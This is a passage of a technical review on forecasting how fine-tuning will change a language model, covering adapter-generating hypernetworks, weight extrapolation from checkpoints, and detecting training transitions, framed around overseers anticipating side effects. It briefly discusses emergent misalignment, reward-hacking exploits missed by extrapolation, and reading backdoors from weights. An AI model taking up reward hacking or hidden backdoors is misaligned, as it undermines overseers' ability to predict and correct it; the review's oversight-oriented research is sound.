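$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_c \, L(\theta_0 + H_\phi(c);\, D_c)$$

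Training changes only the hypernetwork and leaves the starting model frozen, as in *Parametric Skills* (2026), which turns written descriptions of skills into LoRA adapters.

Regression training needs a stock of finished runs. Someone fine-tunes the model on each dataset in the ordinary way and records the change $\Delta_c$, which the hypernetwork then learns to reproduce:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_c \, \lVert H_\phi(c) - \Delta_c \rVert^2$$

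Only regression is meant to imitate what training would do. Under the task loss, any weights that give the right answers are equally good, including weights that no ordinary run would reach. The task loss also doesn't include the learning rate or the number of steps, both of which helped determine every $\Delta_c$.

Regression can fail because two runs of the same recipe end at different weights, and predicting their average minimizes the squared error. In a LoRA adapter where $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, and the random start may decide which pair a run ends at. Their average is (0, 0), an adapter that does nothing. Regressing on the product $BA$ avoids this failure, but an average of several trained networks may still behave like none of them.

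### From architectures to checkpoints

David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced hypernetworks under that name in 2016. Graph hypernetworks, which came a few years later, take in an architecture as a graph of connected operations. They output weights for each operation, even for architectures they weren't trained on. Schürholt and colleagues point out that these methods learn from the underlying dataset, so they are task-loss methods. In *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025), Zeng, Yin and colleagues add that the generated weights often performed worse than trained ones, so researchers mainly used them to initialize training or to compare candidate architectures.

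Networks that perform equally well can also have different kinds of weights. *NNiT* (2026) compares 35 controllers generated by a graph hypernetwork with 35 trained by ordinary gradient descent on the robot task PickCube. Both groups succeeded more than 99% of the time. Beyond the first layer, the trained weights shared little spatial structure across seeds, while the generated weights had the same kind of banded pattern in every layer.

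A separate line of work learns from checkpoints. In 2022 William Peebles and others built G.pt, a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into data by removing the noise step by step) that produces weights for small networks. They trained it on millions of checkpoints from tens of thousands of runs, with each checkpoint labeled with its test loss. Given a network's current weights and a desired loss, G.pt outputs new weights meant to have that loss, and it can go from random weights to a working classifier in one update. The user chooses the outcome and gets weights to match, whereas a forecaster has to predict the outcome from the training recipe.

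To generate new networks, SANE fits a smooth distribution to the codes of a few example networks, draws new codes from it and decodes them into weights. The user then tests the networks, keeps the best, and can repeat the process with those as the new examples. This procedure works for finding a good network but not for prediction, because it selects unusually good outcomes and a forecast should describe typical ones.

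### LoRA adapters from a description or a few prompts

For language models, researchers generate adapters instead of full sets of weights. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated a type of adapter that predates LoRA, and *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA adapters from a list of a dialect's features.

The best-known system is *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI. It is a hypernetwork that turns a short description of a task into an adapter, and the team trained it with both objectives, regression and task loss. With regression onto nine trained adapters, the reconstructed adapters matched the scores of the originals, although Sakana AI calls the compression lossy in its announcement. Because those nine training runs had already happened, this tested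 only whether the hypernetwork could store their results, not whether it could predict the result of a new run. Charakorn and colleagues report on their conference poster that training on task loss generalized better than regression, the objective that imitates training.

The main version learned from 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 examples, and generated adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives average accuracies on eight benchmarks: 60.0% with no adapter, 73.9% with generated adapters and 75.8% with adapters trained for each task. The generated adapters achieved 88% of the gain from training an adapter for each task. A single adapter trained on all 479 tasks reached 71.9%, or 75% of the gain, without being tailored to any particular task, so most of the improvement must come from something the tasks share. Tailoring still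 has some effect, since descriptions that didn't fit the task lowered the scores. The Decoder notes that the results depend on how closely a new task resembles the training tasks.

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to forecasting because it used regression and tested it on new datasets. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on seven common-sense datasets and saved the adapters. Each training example for the generator paired a random batch of 128 prompts with an adapter trained on the same dataset. The generator received the prompts, without answers, and learned to output the adapter. For each test, they left one dataset out of the generator's training and then gave it prompts from that dataset.

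On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the generated adapter scored 51.6%, compared with 38.3% for the unadapted model. The main comparison is with adapters trained on the other datasets, which averaged 39.5% and are a weak baseline. An adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 40.7% after about 75 steps and was slightly ahead of the generated one after 300. The method also needs varied training data. Its average gain over the other datasets' adapters was 12.1 points with six training datasets, 11.4 with four, 0.8 with three, and −1.4 with two.

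A third system, LoRAGen, generates adapters with a diffusion model. According to Papernotes' *LoRAGen*, a third-party summary, it came within 0.2 points of task-specific adapters with FLAN-T5-Large on seven language tasks of the kind it had been trained on. A plain average of the trained adapters came within 0.4 points.

| Generator and test | No adapter | Untailored comparison | Generated adapter | Adapter trained for the task |
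|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA, 8 benchmarks | 60.0 | 71.9 (one adapter for 479 tasks) | 73.9 | 75.8 |
| Drag-and-Drop, ARC-Challenge | 38.3 | 39.5 (mean score of other datasets' adapters) | 51.6 | 40.7 (about 75 steps) |
| LoRAGen, 7 FLAN tasks | 36.8 | 95.8 (average of the adapters) | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Text-to-LoRA, same 7 tasks | 36.8 | 95.8 (average of the adapters) | 88.7 | 96.2 |

A hypernetwork can also take a document as input instead of a task description. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document in its prompt as it would with the document there. Its hypernetwork does this in one pass, taking as input the activations that the document produces in the frozen model and outputting an adapter. The hypernetwork is trained to minimize the difference between the answers the model gives with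 the adapter alone and those it gives with the document in its prompt. This is a form of task-loss training in which the model's own answers are the target.

On 100 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the generated adapters reached 0.866 of the score the model gets with the document in its prompt. Ordinary distillation reached 0.506 with 20 machine-written questions per document. With 100 questions, it reached 0.650 but took more than ten minutes per document. Distilling directly on the test question reached 0.988. By late 2026, researchers were also generating adapters for agents. *LatentSkill* (2026) encodes written skills as adapters, and *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights after spoken or written feedback from a supervisor.

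### New weights or copies?

A generator trained on checkpoints might only reproduce them. Zeng and colleagues tested this on four methods: G.pt, an earlier hyper-representation generator from the group behind SANE, HyperDiffusion (for small networks that each store a 3D shape) and p-diff (for image classifiers). They measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest training checkpoint, allowing for reordered neurons where the method had used reordering. They compared this with the distance from each training checkpoint to the nearest other training checkpoint.

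Networks generated by HyperDiffusion were an average distance of 7.0 from the nearest existing checkpoint, compared with 109.5 for newly trained networks. For the hyper-representations, the averages were 8.1 and 50.0. The averages for G.pt were closer together, at 2.25 and 3.64. The outputs also looked copied, with almost the same class boundaries and 3D shapes as those of the nearest checkpoint.

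Similar behavior would be acceptable if the generators offered a better trade-off between novelty and quality than simpler methods. Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to training checkpoints until the noisy copies' errors on test images overlapped with the originals' errors about as much as the generated networks' errors did. The noisy classifiers were often as accurate as the generated ones, or more so, and for the 3D shapes there was no significant difference. P-diff did better than adding noise, but its training set was 300 checkpoints from consecutive steps of a single run, and averaging 16 of them chosen at random gave about the same accuracy and novelty. Changing the generator's size, training time or regularization didn't help. Adding reordered copies of the weights to the training data didn't help either, and it stopped HyperDiffusion from producing meaningful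 shapes.

A generator that outputs weights close to those of a stored run can predict a new run correctly only when the new run resembles a stored one. In that case, looking up the nearest stored run would be simpler. This is a serious objection to forecasting by regression on checkpoints.

The first reply to this critique is that it covers only part of the field. Task-loss hypernetworks never receive checkpoints, so they have none to copy, and in the PickCube comparison the generated controllers differed widely from one another (their mean cosine similarity, explained below, was 0.07). The four methods also had little or no information about a new task, whereas Drag-and-Drop does have such information. Liang and colleagues compared it with RPG, an earlier generator, and found that both usually reproduced adapters for familiar datasets but only Drag-and-Drop worked on unfamiliar ones.

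That result is good evidence against plain copying but weaker evidence against interpolation, because the 39.5% for the other datasets' adapters is the mean of their separate scores. A blend of adapters can score higher than the average of its components, as the LoRAGen table suggests. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) also says that many weight generators assume new tasks will resemble the training tasks, and that performance often drops sharply when they don't.

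### A generated adapter as a forecast

Even if a generator's adapters matched trained ones on every benchmark, an overseer could not infer that they had the same side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at two learning rates, and these ordinary runs had nearly equal task performance but very different amounts of misalignment. A hypernetwork that receives only a task description cannot distinguish the two runs.

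A generated adapter can score higher than the trained one and still be a poor prediction of training. On ARC-Challenge, the Drag-and-Drop adapter scored 10.9 points above the adapter from the short run, so it was the better adapter but mispredicted the run's result by 10.9 points. Doc-to-LoRA also overshoots ordinary distillation. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that their hypernetwork imitates distillation over many more questions than any single document supplied. They also suggest that it may have learned a form of distillation biased by the assumption that every later question will concern the document. If the second explanation is right, the hypernetwork would be least reliable on questions unrelated to the training data, which is where emergent misalignment appears.

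The weights also differ. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters generated by Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, a similar system, with adapters fine-tuned on the same passages, either on the text itself or on questions and answers about it. An adapter's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two adapters change the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated.

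| Model | Source of the adapters | Average size | Average similarity between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning on text | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning on text | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 |

SHINE's adapters are about 25 to 34 times as large as the fine-tuned ones, and most of each adapter is a component shared by all of them, regardless of the passage. Any side effect of that component would appear for every document and would have no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison calls for some caution because different weights can produce the same behavior, and because neither kind of fine-tuning in it was context distillation, which Doc-to-LoRA approximates. Still, someone who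 inspected a generated adapter to learn how training would change the weights would be badly misled.

No study seems to have directly compared the unintended behaviors of generated and trained adapters. The closest safety work uses generation as a repair tool. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates weights from a model's activations to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged, and *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters for chosen sets of safety policies. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a network to translate unsafe adapters into safe ones. According to the paper, the network can make attacks fail more often either by moving each adapter in the direction that safety training would have moved it or by pushing all adapters into one generic safe region, which also erases their expertise. A generated adapter may therefore match a trained one's safety score but change the model in a different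 way.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune a model on each of the secure and insecure code datasets from the work on emergent misalignment, using several seeds, then generate an adapter for each dataset and compare the rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The current Drag-and-Drop design would fail this test if the two datasets shared their prompts, because it takes only prompts as input and would return the same adapter for both. Adding the answers to the input might fix that, but when Liang and colleagues tried this on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 27.0%. They attribute the drop to the answers in those datasets, which were mostly single letters and so did little to distinguish one dataset from another. Code answers would at least be more varied.

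## Extrapolating a training run from its checkpoints

A training run's checkpoints show which way the weights are moving and how fast. A forecaster can extend this movement to a later step and test the predicted model before the real one exists. Most researchers who extrapolate weights do so to skip training steps and save compute. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that they haven't systematically asked where in a network, or at what stage of training, the movement is regular. Forecasting is also harder than skipping steps, because it can't rely on further training to correct small errors the way skipping can.

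### Lines, parabolas and running averages

The simplest predictor draws a straight line through the last two checkpoints. If they are $\Delta$ steps apart, the prediction for $K$ steps ahead is

$$\hat\theta_{t+K} = \theta_t + \frac{K}{\Delta}(\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta})$$

If a weight went from 0.10 to 0.12 in the last 50 steps, the line puts it at 0.14 after 50 more. A parabola through three checkpoints also takes into account whether the movement is slowing down or speeding up, by adding the term

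$$\frac{K(K+\Delta)}{2\Delta^2}\,(d_1 - d_2)$$

where $d_1$ is the change in the weights over the last $\Delta$ steps and $d_2$ the change over the $\Delta$ steps before those.

Suppose the same weight was at 0.06 one checkpoint earlier. It moved by 0.04 and then by 0.02, so the parabola predicts that it will still be at 0.12 after the next 50 steps.

The third predictor needs only the current checkpoint and the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Repeating the current update $K$ times gives, apart from small corrections,

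$$\hat\theta_{t+K} = \theta_t - K\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) tried all three on two language models, GPT-2 with 124 million weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. He trained both from random weights for 2,000 steps, with five seeds each, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. At a checkpoint, the method loads the predicted weights and measures their loss on held-out text. Under the strict rule, it accepts the leap only if this loss is lower than the checkpoint's. Otherwise, training would continue from the checkpoint.

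McEntire also sorted the checkpoints into three regimes. He ran 100 fixed sentences through the model at each checkpoint and compared the final-layer activations with those from 50 steps earlier. Very similar activations meant a stable regime, very different ones a chaotic regime, and anything between a transition regime. The straight line lowered the loss in these shares of cases:

| Model and regime | Share of checkpoints | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 25 steps |
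|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transition | 60% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, stable | 34% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5, transition | 31% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 22.9% |

Even in the best row, most five-step leaps failed to lower the loss, and at 100 steps only 6.2% succeeded. The larger model was more predictable in its transition regime, but 64% of its checkpoints were in the chaotic regime, compared with 4% for GPT-2. McEntire writes that no predictor works in the chaotic regime, although he tested only the other two regimes. He also set the thresholds between regimes using GPT-2 and warns that larger models may need different ones, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

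A looser rule accepted any leap whose loss was within 5% of the current loss, and 94.6% of the 25-step leaps for Qwen2.5 passed. This is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because a prediction that left every weight unchanged would always pass. Neither rule compares the predicted model with the one that real training would have produced 25 steps later.

The running averages failed. Five steps ahead, GPT-2's predicted loss was 201, up from a current loss of 1.64. McEntire concludes that optimizer averages are unsuitable for predicting weights, but his printed formula lacks the minus sign and the learning rate. The learning rate was at most 0.00005, so a step computed without it would be at least 20,000 times too long, and without the minus sign it would go in the wrong direction. This probably explains the failure, since five correctly scaled steps would move a typical weight by no more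 than about 0.00025. (His printed parabola also has $K-\Delta$ where it needs $K+\Delta$. This looks like a misprint, because the printed version would match the line at 50 steps, where his results for the two differ.) *Weight Prediction Boosts the Convergence of AdamW* (2023) predicts weights from the update rule of AdamW, a variant of Adam, and reports better training.

### Predictors that learn from other runs

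A predictor can also learn from reference runs how weights usually move. In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) observed that most weights barely change during training, while a small minority keep rising or falling. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons on weight histories from a single handwritten-digit classifier. Their network takes a weight's values at steps $0$, $0.4t$, $0.7t$ and $t$ and predicts its value at step $2t$, so at step 3,000 it predicts the value at step 6,000.

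The same predictor worked on other networks and datasets. A CIFAR-10 classifier that normally needed 40,000 steps to reach 85.7% accuracy reached it in about 28,000 with two or three jumps. Accuracy sometimes dropped right after a jump and recovered within a few steps of ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to predicting each weight separately, which disturbs the relationships between weights.

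*Learning to Boost Training by Periodic Nowcasting Near Future Weights* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2023) makes such jumps at regular intervals. Its Weight Nowcaster Network uses the weights from five epochs (passes through the data) to predict the weights five epochs later. Ordinary training then runs for another five epochs before the next prediction. The network still treats each weight separately.

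Its successor, NiNo, represents the network as a graph of connected neurons, so the prediction for one weight can depend on its neighbors. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) fits NiNo to 1.6 million checkpoints from 1,000 small runs. NiNo takes five checkpoints 200 steps apart and can predict the weights different numbers of steps ahead. The paper uses it to predict further ahead early in training and less far later, when the weights change less.

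On nine tasks with networks of 14,000 to 3.4 million weights, NiNo reached the target performance in 48.9% fewer steps than Adam alone. The original nowcaster cut steps by 26.5%, and fitting a line to each weight's history cut them by 27.3%, so the nowcaster may have learned little more than linear extrapolation. Adding NiNo's scaling method and shrinking jumps to the nowcaster raised its reduction to 39.8%, which closed more than half of the gap to NiNo. On larger networks, NiNo cut steps by about 40% at 7 million weights, 15% at 29 million, and 30% on a Llama-style model with 111 million.

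Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tried to predict much further ahead, which they call farcasting. Their predictor has one layer and uses only the first and most recent observed values of each weight. It outputs all future values at once, so errors in one predicted step don't feed into the next.

| Method | Observed | Predicted | Largest network in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
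| Introspection | 4 values up to step $t$ | step $2t$ | ImageNet classifier |
| Weight nowcasting | 5 epochs | 5 epochs ahead | 3.4 million weights in the nine-task comparison |
| NiNo | 5 snapshots, 200 steps apart | adjustable | 111 million weights |
| Farcasting, digit classifier | 11 snapshots | next 90 | 1.2 million weights |
| Farcasting, DistilBERT | 5 snapshots | next 25 | 67 million weights |

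The farcasting results are weaker than the long horizons suggest. On the digit classifier, a predictor given the first and latest values of each weight had 23% less squared error at step 20 than one given only the latest value, which can't tell which way the weight is moving. At step 100, the reduction was only 5%. On DistilBERT, a small language model, the team fitted the predictor to the first half of one run and tested it on the second half. Its error was about 20 times as large at step 20 as at step 30, even though step 30 is further away, so the good result at step 30 may be luck. The team also didn't compare the predictor with leaving the weights unchanged, which would be a strong baseline if most weights barely move.

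A follow-up paper, *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Shou, Ding and Gao, 2025), trains a model to predict the weights' velocity at each moment, then uses those velocities to extrapolate the weights to the end of the run. Its forecasts of the final weights are about as accurate as those of transformer-based predictors.

### Errors in weights and errors in behavior

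Shou and colleagues scored these two forecasts by the average squared error per weight, which was 0.0000194 for DistilBERT at step 20. Over all 67 million weights, that error puts the predicted model at a distance of 36 from the real one. In the comparison of generated and fine-tuned adapters above, ordinary fine-tuning moved Gemma-2-2B by only 3.5 to 5.6. The models differ, but a forecast with a small error per weight can still miss by more than the distance a whole fine-tuning run moves the weights.

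Direction matters as well as distance. If the predicted weights are off by $e$, the loss changes by approximately

$$g^T e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^T H e$$

where $g$ is the gradient and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves. Take a model with two weights and the loss $50x^2 + 0.005y^2$, trained to its minimum at zero. An error of 0.1 in $x$ raises the loss by 0.5, while the same error in $y$ raises it by 0.00005. Average error in the weights treats the two as equal.

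Checking the predicted model's loss, as McEntire did, is therefore better than checking its weights, but it can still miss a change in behavior. If a model starts to behave very differently on one prompt in 10,000, and its loss on those prompts rises by 5, its average loss rises by only 0.0005. That is within the 0.001 margin by which McEntire's five-step line predictions matched the current loss. An overseer needs to test the predicted model for the behavior in question, and none of the studies above did this for a safety-relevant behavior.

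### Near-linear change in reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for simple extrapolation in large models comes from reinforcement learning. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a program checks each answer, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over a run. Across 12 configurations with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R-squared was between 0.73 and 0.87. The log-probabilities that the models gave to each token in a fixed set of solutions also changed almost linearly, and words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

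A line that fits a finished run well would not necessarily have predicted it. A line fitted to the path of a weight that drifts at random, with no trend, has an R-squared of about 0.4 on average. The supervised fine-tuning run used for comparison had a similar median, 0.43. But its learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.000001 in most of the reinforcement learning runs, so the kind of training may not be the only reason its fit differed from theirs.

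Wang and colleagues think the cause is noise in the reward. The program judges only the final answer, so a good step in a failed solution gets a penalty and a bad step in a successful one gets a bonus. Over many updates these errors cancel out, and what remains is a push toward patterns that successful answers share. In their derivation, the average update points roughly along

$$v_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(\tau) \mid R(\tau)=1\right]$$

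which is the average direction that makes the starting model's own successful answers $\tau$ more likely. The derivation assumes that training stays close to the starting weights. An experiment partly supports the explanation, since randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens in supervised fine-tuning raised the median R-squared from 0.43 to 0.58. Changing the optimizer or raising the learning rate tenfold did not remove the linearity.

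The team then predicted weights from two checkpoints, called anchors, at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$:

$$\hat W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

With anchors at steps 0 and 300 and a target of 900, the factor $\beta$ is 900/300 = 3. A weight that went from 0.0200 to 0.0203 in the first 300 steps gets the predicted value 0.0200 + 3 × 0.0003 = 0.0209. The predicted model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose as the target moved out to about step 900, then fell for later targets. The factor also multiplies any error in the change over the first 300 steps, by three for a target of 900 and by five for a target of 1,500.

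The extrapolated model scored best at step 900, but that doesn't show that it matched the model real training had produced by that step. The difference hardly matters if the goal is faster training. A run that alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones scored above 38% after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100.

Extrapolating the model's output scores instead of its weights gave 44.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.9% for the trained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that real training had deteriorated late in the run, perhaps because the model's outputs had lost their variety, a failure called entropy collapse. The extrapolation produced a better model by missing the deterioration, but this made it a worse forecast, because an overseer would want to foresee the deterioration. In these runs, the weights stopped changing linearly near the collapse. If the linearity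 broke down first, a worsening linear fit could warn of the collapse, but the team did not determine which came first.

Their derivation also suggests a limit on safety forecasts. The direction $v_R$ averages over answers that already succeed at the start of training, so an exploit that the starting model almost never tries contributes almost nothing to it, however much reward the exploit would earn later.

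### Predicting accuracy instead of weights

An overseer who wants one number about the finished model doesn't need to predict its weights. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) predicted the later accuracy of image classifiers in nine model zoos. Their predictors receive the accuracy and loss so far, features of the current and recent checkpoints (layer statistics or SANE codes), or both. One version predicts accuracy five epochs ahead, and another predicts final accuracy.

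Accuracy partway through training can be a poor predictor of final accuracy because learning curves cross. Among 192 ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy ranking at epoch 10 agreed with the final ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.81. By epoch 50, tau had fallen to 0.55, so the ranking became less informative for a while as training continued.

The team tested the predictions by repeatedly stopping the runs with the lowest predicted accuracy and then checking how much worse the best survivor was than the best network in the zoo. For the three zoos of ResNets and vision transformers, the average losses were:

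| Basis for stopping runs | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.43 |
| LCNet, an earlier predictor that uses only the accuracy history | 2.47 |
| Boosted trees on accuracy and loss history | 0.51 |
| Boosted trees on weight statistics | 0.18 |
| Boosted trees on both | 0.17 |

The history of accuracy and loss accounts for most of the improvement. Adding weight statistics helps somewhat, especially in identifying the whole group of best networks, where it raised the share that survived from 20% to 72%. In the other six zoos, which contain simpler networks, stopping runs by current accuracy lost only half a point, and the predictors could hardly improve on that.

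Here too, weight statistics may partly reveal the training configuration, as Städeli and colleagues acknowledge. Networks in the difficult zoos differ in width, and they did not test a predictor that receives the configuration directly. They also fitted a separate predictor for each zoo, so each one had learned from complete runs of the same kind. Unlike a line through two checkpoints, such a predictor can anticipate a change in direction, but only one that occurred in those earlier runs.

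### Where smooth extrapolation fails

The clearest example of a late turn is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and learns the general rule only much later. Alethea Power and others at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic with remainders. In their best-known run, accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on new examples hardly improved until about step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Someone extrapolating accuracy on new examples from the first 50,000 steps would have predicted that the network would never learn the rule.

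Language models also acquire some abilities abruptly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic found that small transformers form induction heads within a short period early in training. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same period.

Some jumps are smooth changes in disguise. Suppose that the log-odds of a certain kind of answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, rise in a straight line during training. In this invented example, the share of such answers starts at 0.01% and reaches 0.1% after 100 steps:

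| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Line through the first two shares | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.28% | 0.37% | 0.46% |

A line fitted to the log-odds predicts the takeover exactly, but one fitted to the shares misses it. Measuring a share of 0.01% is difficult, however, because it takes tens of thousands of samples. Strict scoring can also make gradual change look sudden. If a test requires ten correct tokens in a row and each is right with the same independent probability, raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises the pass rate from 11% to 60%.

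Grokking is more than an effect of scoring, but it also has gradual precursors. Neel Nanda and others (2023) worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition and found that the general solution formed well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when further training removed what the network had memorized. Measures based on the general solution improved steadily while test accuracy was still flat. But the researchers could define these measures only because they had already analyzed a finished network. Researchers could use such measures to anticipate the same transition in a repeat run, but not to anticipate an unfamiliar one.

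Changes in the training recipe cause a different kind of failure. In plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate halves the length of each step, so a line fitted before the change overshoots. A forecaster who knows the learning-rate schedule can partly correct for this by measuring time as the sum of the learning rates used so far instead of the number of steps. A change of data is harder to correct for, because gradients from the new data did not affect the earlier checkpoints. Wang and colleagues suspect that weights follow a new straight line after each change of data, but they did not test this. If they are right, the forecaster has to fit a new line to checkpoints saved after each change.

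### Degeneracy as a warning sign

Several researchers have looked for a general measure of approaching transitions in the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. The local learning coefficient describes how degenerate that shape is, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's loss. For small $\varepsilon$, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

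$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With one weight and the loss $w^2$, the loss stays below 0.0001 as long as $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. With the loss $w^4$ the range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A lower coefficient therefore means a more degenerate checkpoint. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, and in neural networks it is usually much lower.

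Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Edmund Lau and others proposed an estimate in 2023. They start from the checkpoint $w^*$, let the weights wander under noisy training while a pull keeps them nearby, and measure how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The theory assumes the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of a run.

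In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and others tracked the local learning coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient leveled off. The stages matched changes in behavior, from learning which tokens often follow each other to forming induction heads. But the researchers drew the boundaries on the completed curve, so the result doesn't show that the coefficient can predict transitions in advance. A fair test would use some runs to set a rule for flagging upcoming transitions, apply it to new runs as they happen, and count missed transitions and false alarms.

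There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the coefficient alone can give a warning. In the Bayesian theory it comes from, a region of weights with loss $L_2$ and coefficient $\lambda_2$ becomes preferable to the current region, with $L_1$ and $\lambda_1$, approximately when

$$n(L_1 - L_2) > (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n$$

Suppose the new region has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 20. With 10,000 examples, the left side is 100 and the right side is 184, so the current region is preferable. With 100,000 examples, the values are 1,000 and 230, so the new region is preferable. Predicting the change requires $L_2$ and $\lambda_2$. The run has not reached the new region, so measurements around the current checkpoint don't provide these values, though reference runs might. Gradient descent also doesn't follow the Bayesian theory exactly. Even a reliable prediction that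 a change was coming would not identify which behavior would change.

More specific measurements can do that, such as probes trained to detect early signs of reward hacking, or short training runs on a copy of the checkpoint. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) uses the second approach on small networks, giving each copy 100 updates on a new task and recording how far its loss falls.

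## Reading what fine-tuning changed in a language model's weights

After a short training run on a copy of a model, subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights isolates what the training changed. Several groups have built readers, methods that turn such a change into an alarm, a score or a description in English. The groups have mostly tested these readers on finished runs, to find out what someone has taught a model. A reader that worked on the change from a short run might also help forecast a longer run.

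### Why a difference is easier to read

A model's full weights are hard to interpret partly because reordering its neurons changes the list of weights without changing the function the model computes. Fine-tuning normally moves the weights too little to reorder the neurons, so each position in the list has the same role before and after. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones also removes whatever the starting model could already do, which is nearly everything the fine-tuned weights encode.

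The change to a weight matrix can also be split into simple terms. A singular value decomposition writes it as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

For an incoming activation $a$, each term in the singular value decomposition of the weight change adds $\sigma_i (v_i^T a)\, u_i$ to the layer's output. The direction $v_i$ determines which inputs the term responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. A rank-32 LoRA adapter has at most 32 such terms per matrix, while an arbitrary change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have 4,096.

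When fine-tuning trains all the weights, the change is less concentrated in a few directions. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined three fully fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. In a typical layer, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one large matrix. They would account for 2.5% if the change were spread evenly over all 640 directions.

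Adapters have a different problem because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product $BA$. For any invertible matrix $G$, the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ gives the same change as $B$ and $A$, so a predictor that takes the stored matrices as input may learn arbitrary details of how a run factored that change.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before any learning starts. They first factor each thin matrix as $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^T = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

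$$BA = Q_B \,(R_B R_A^T)\, Q_A^T$$

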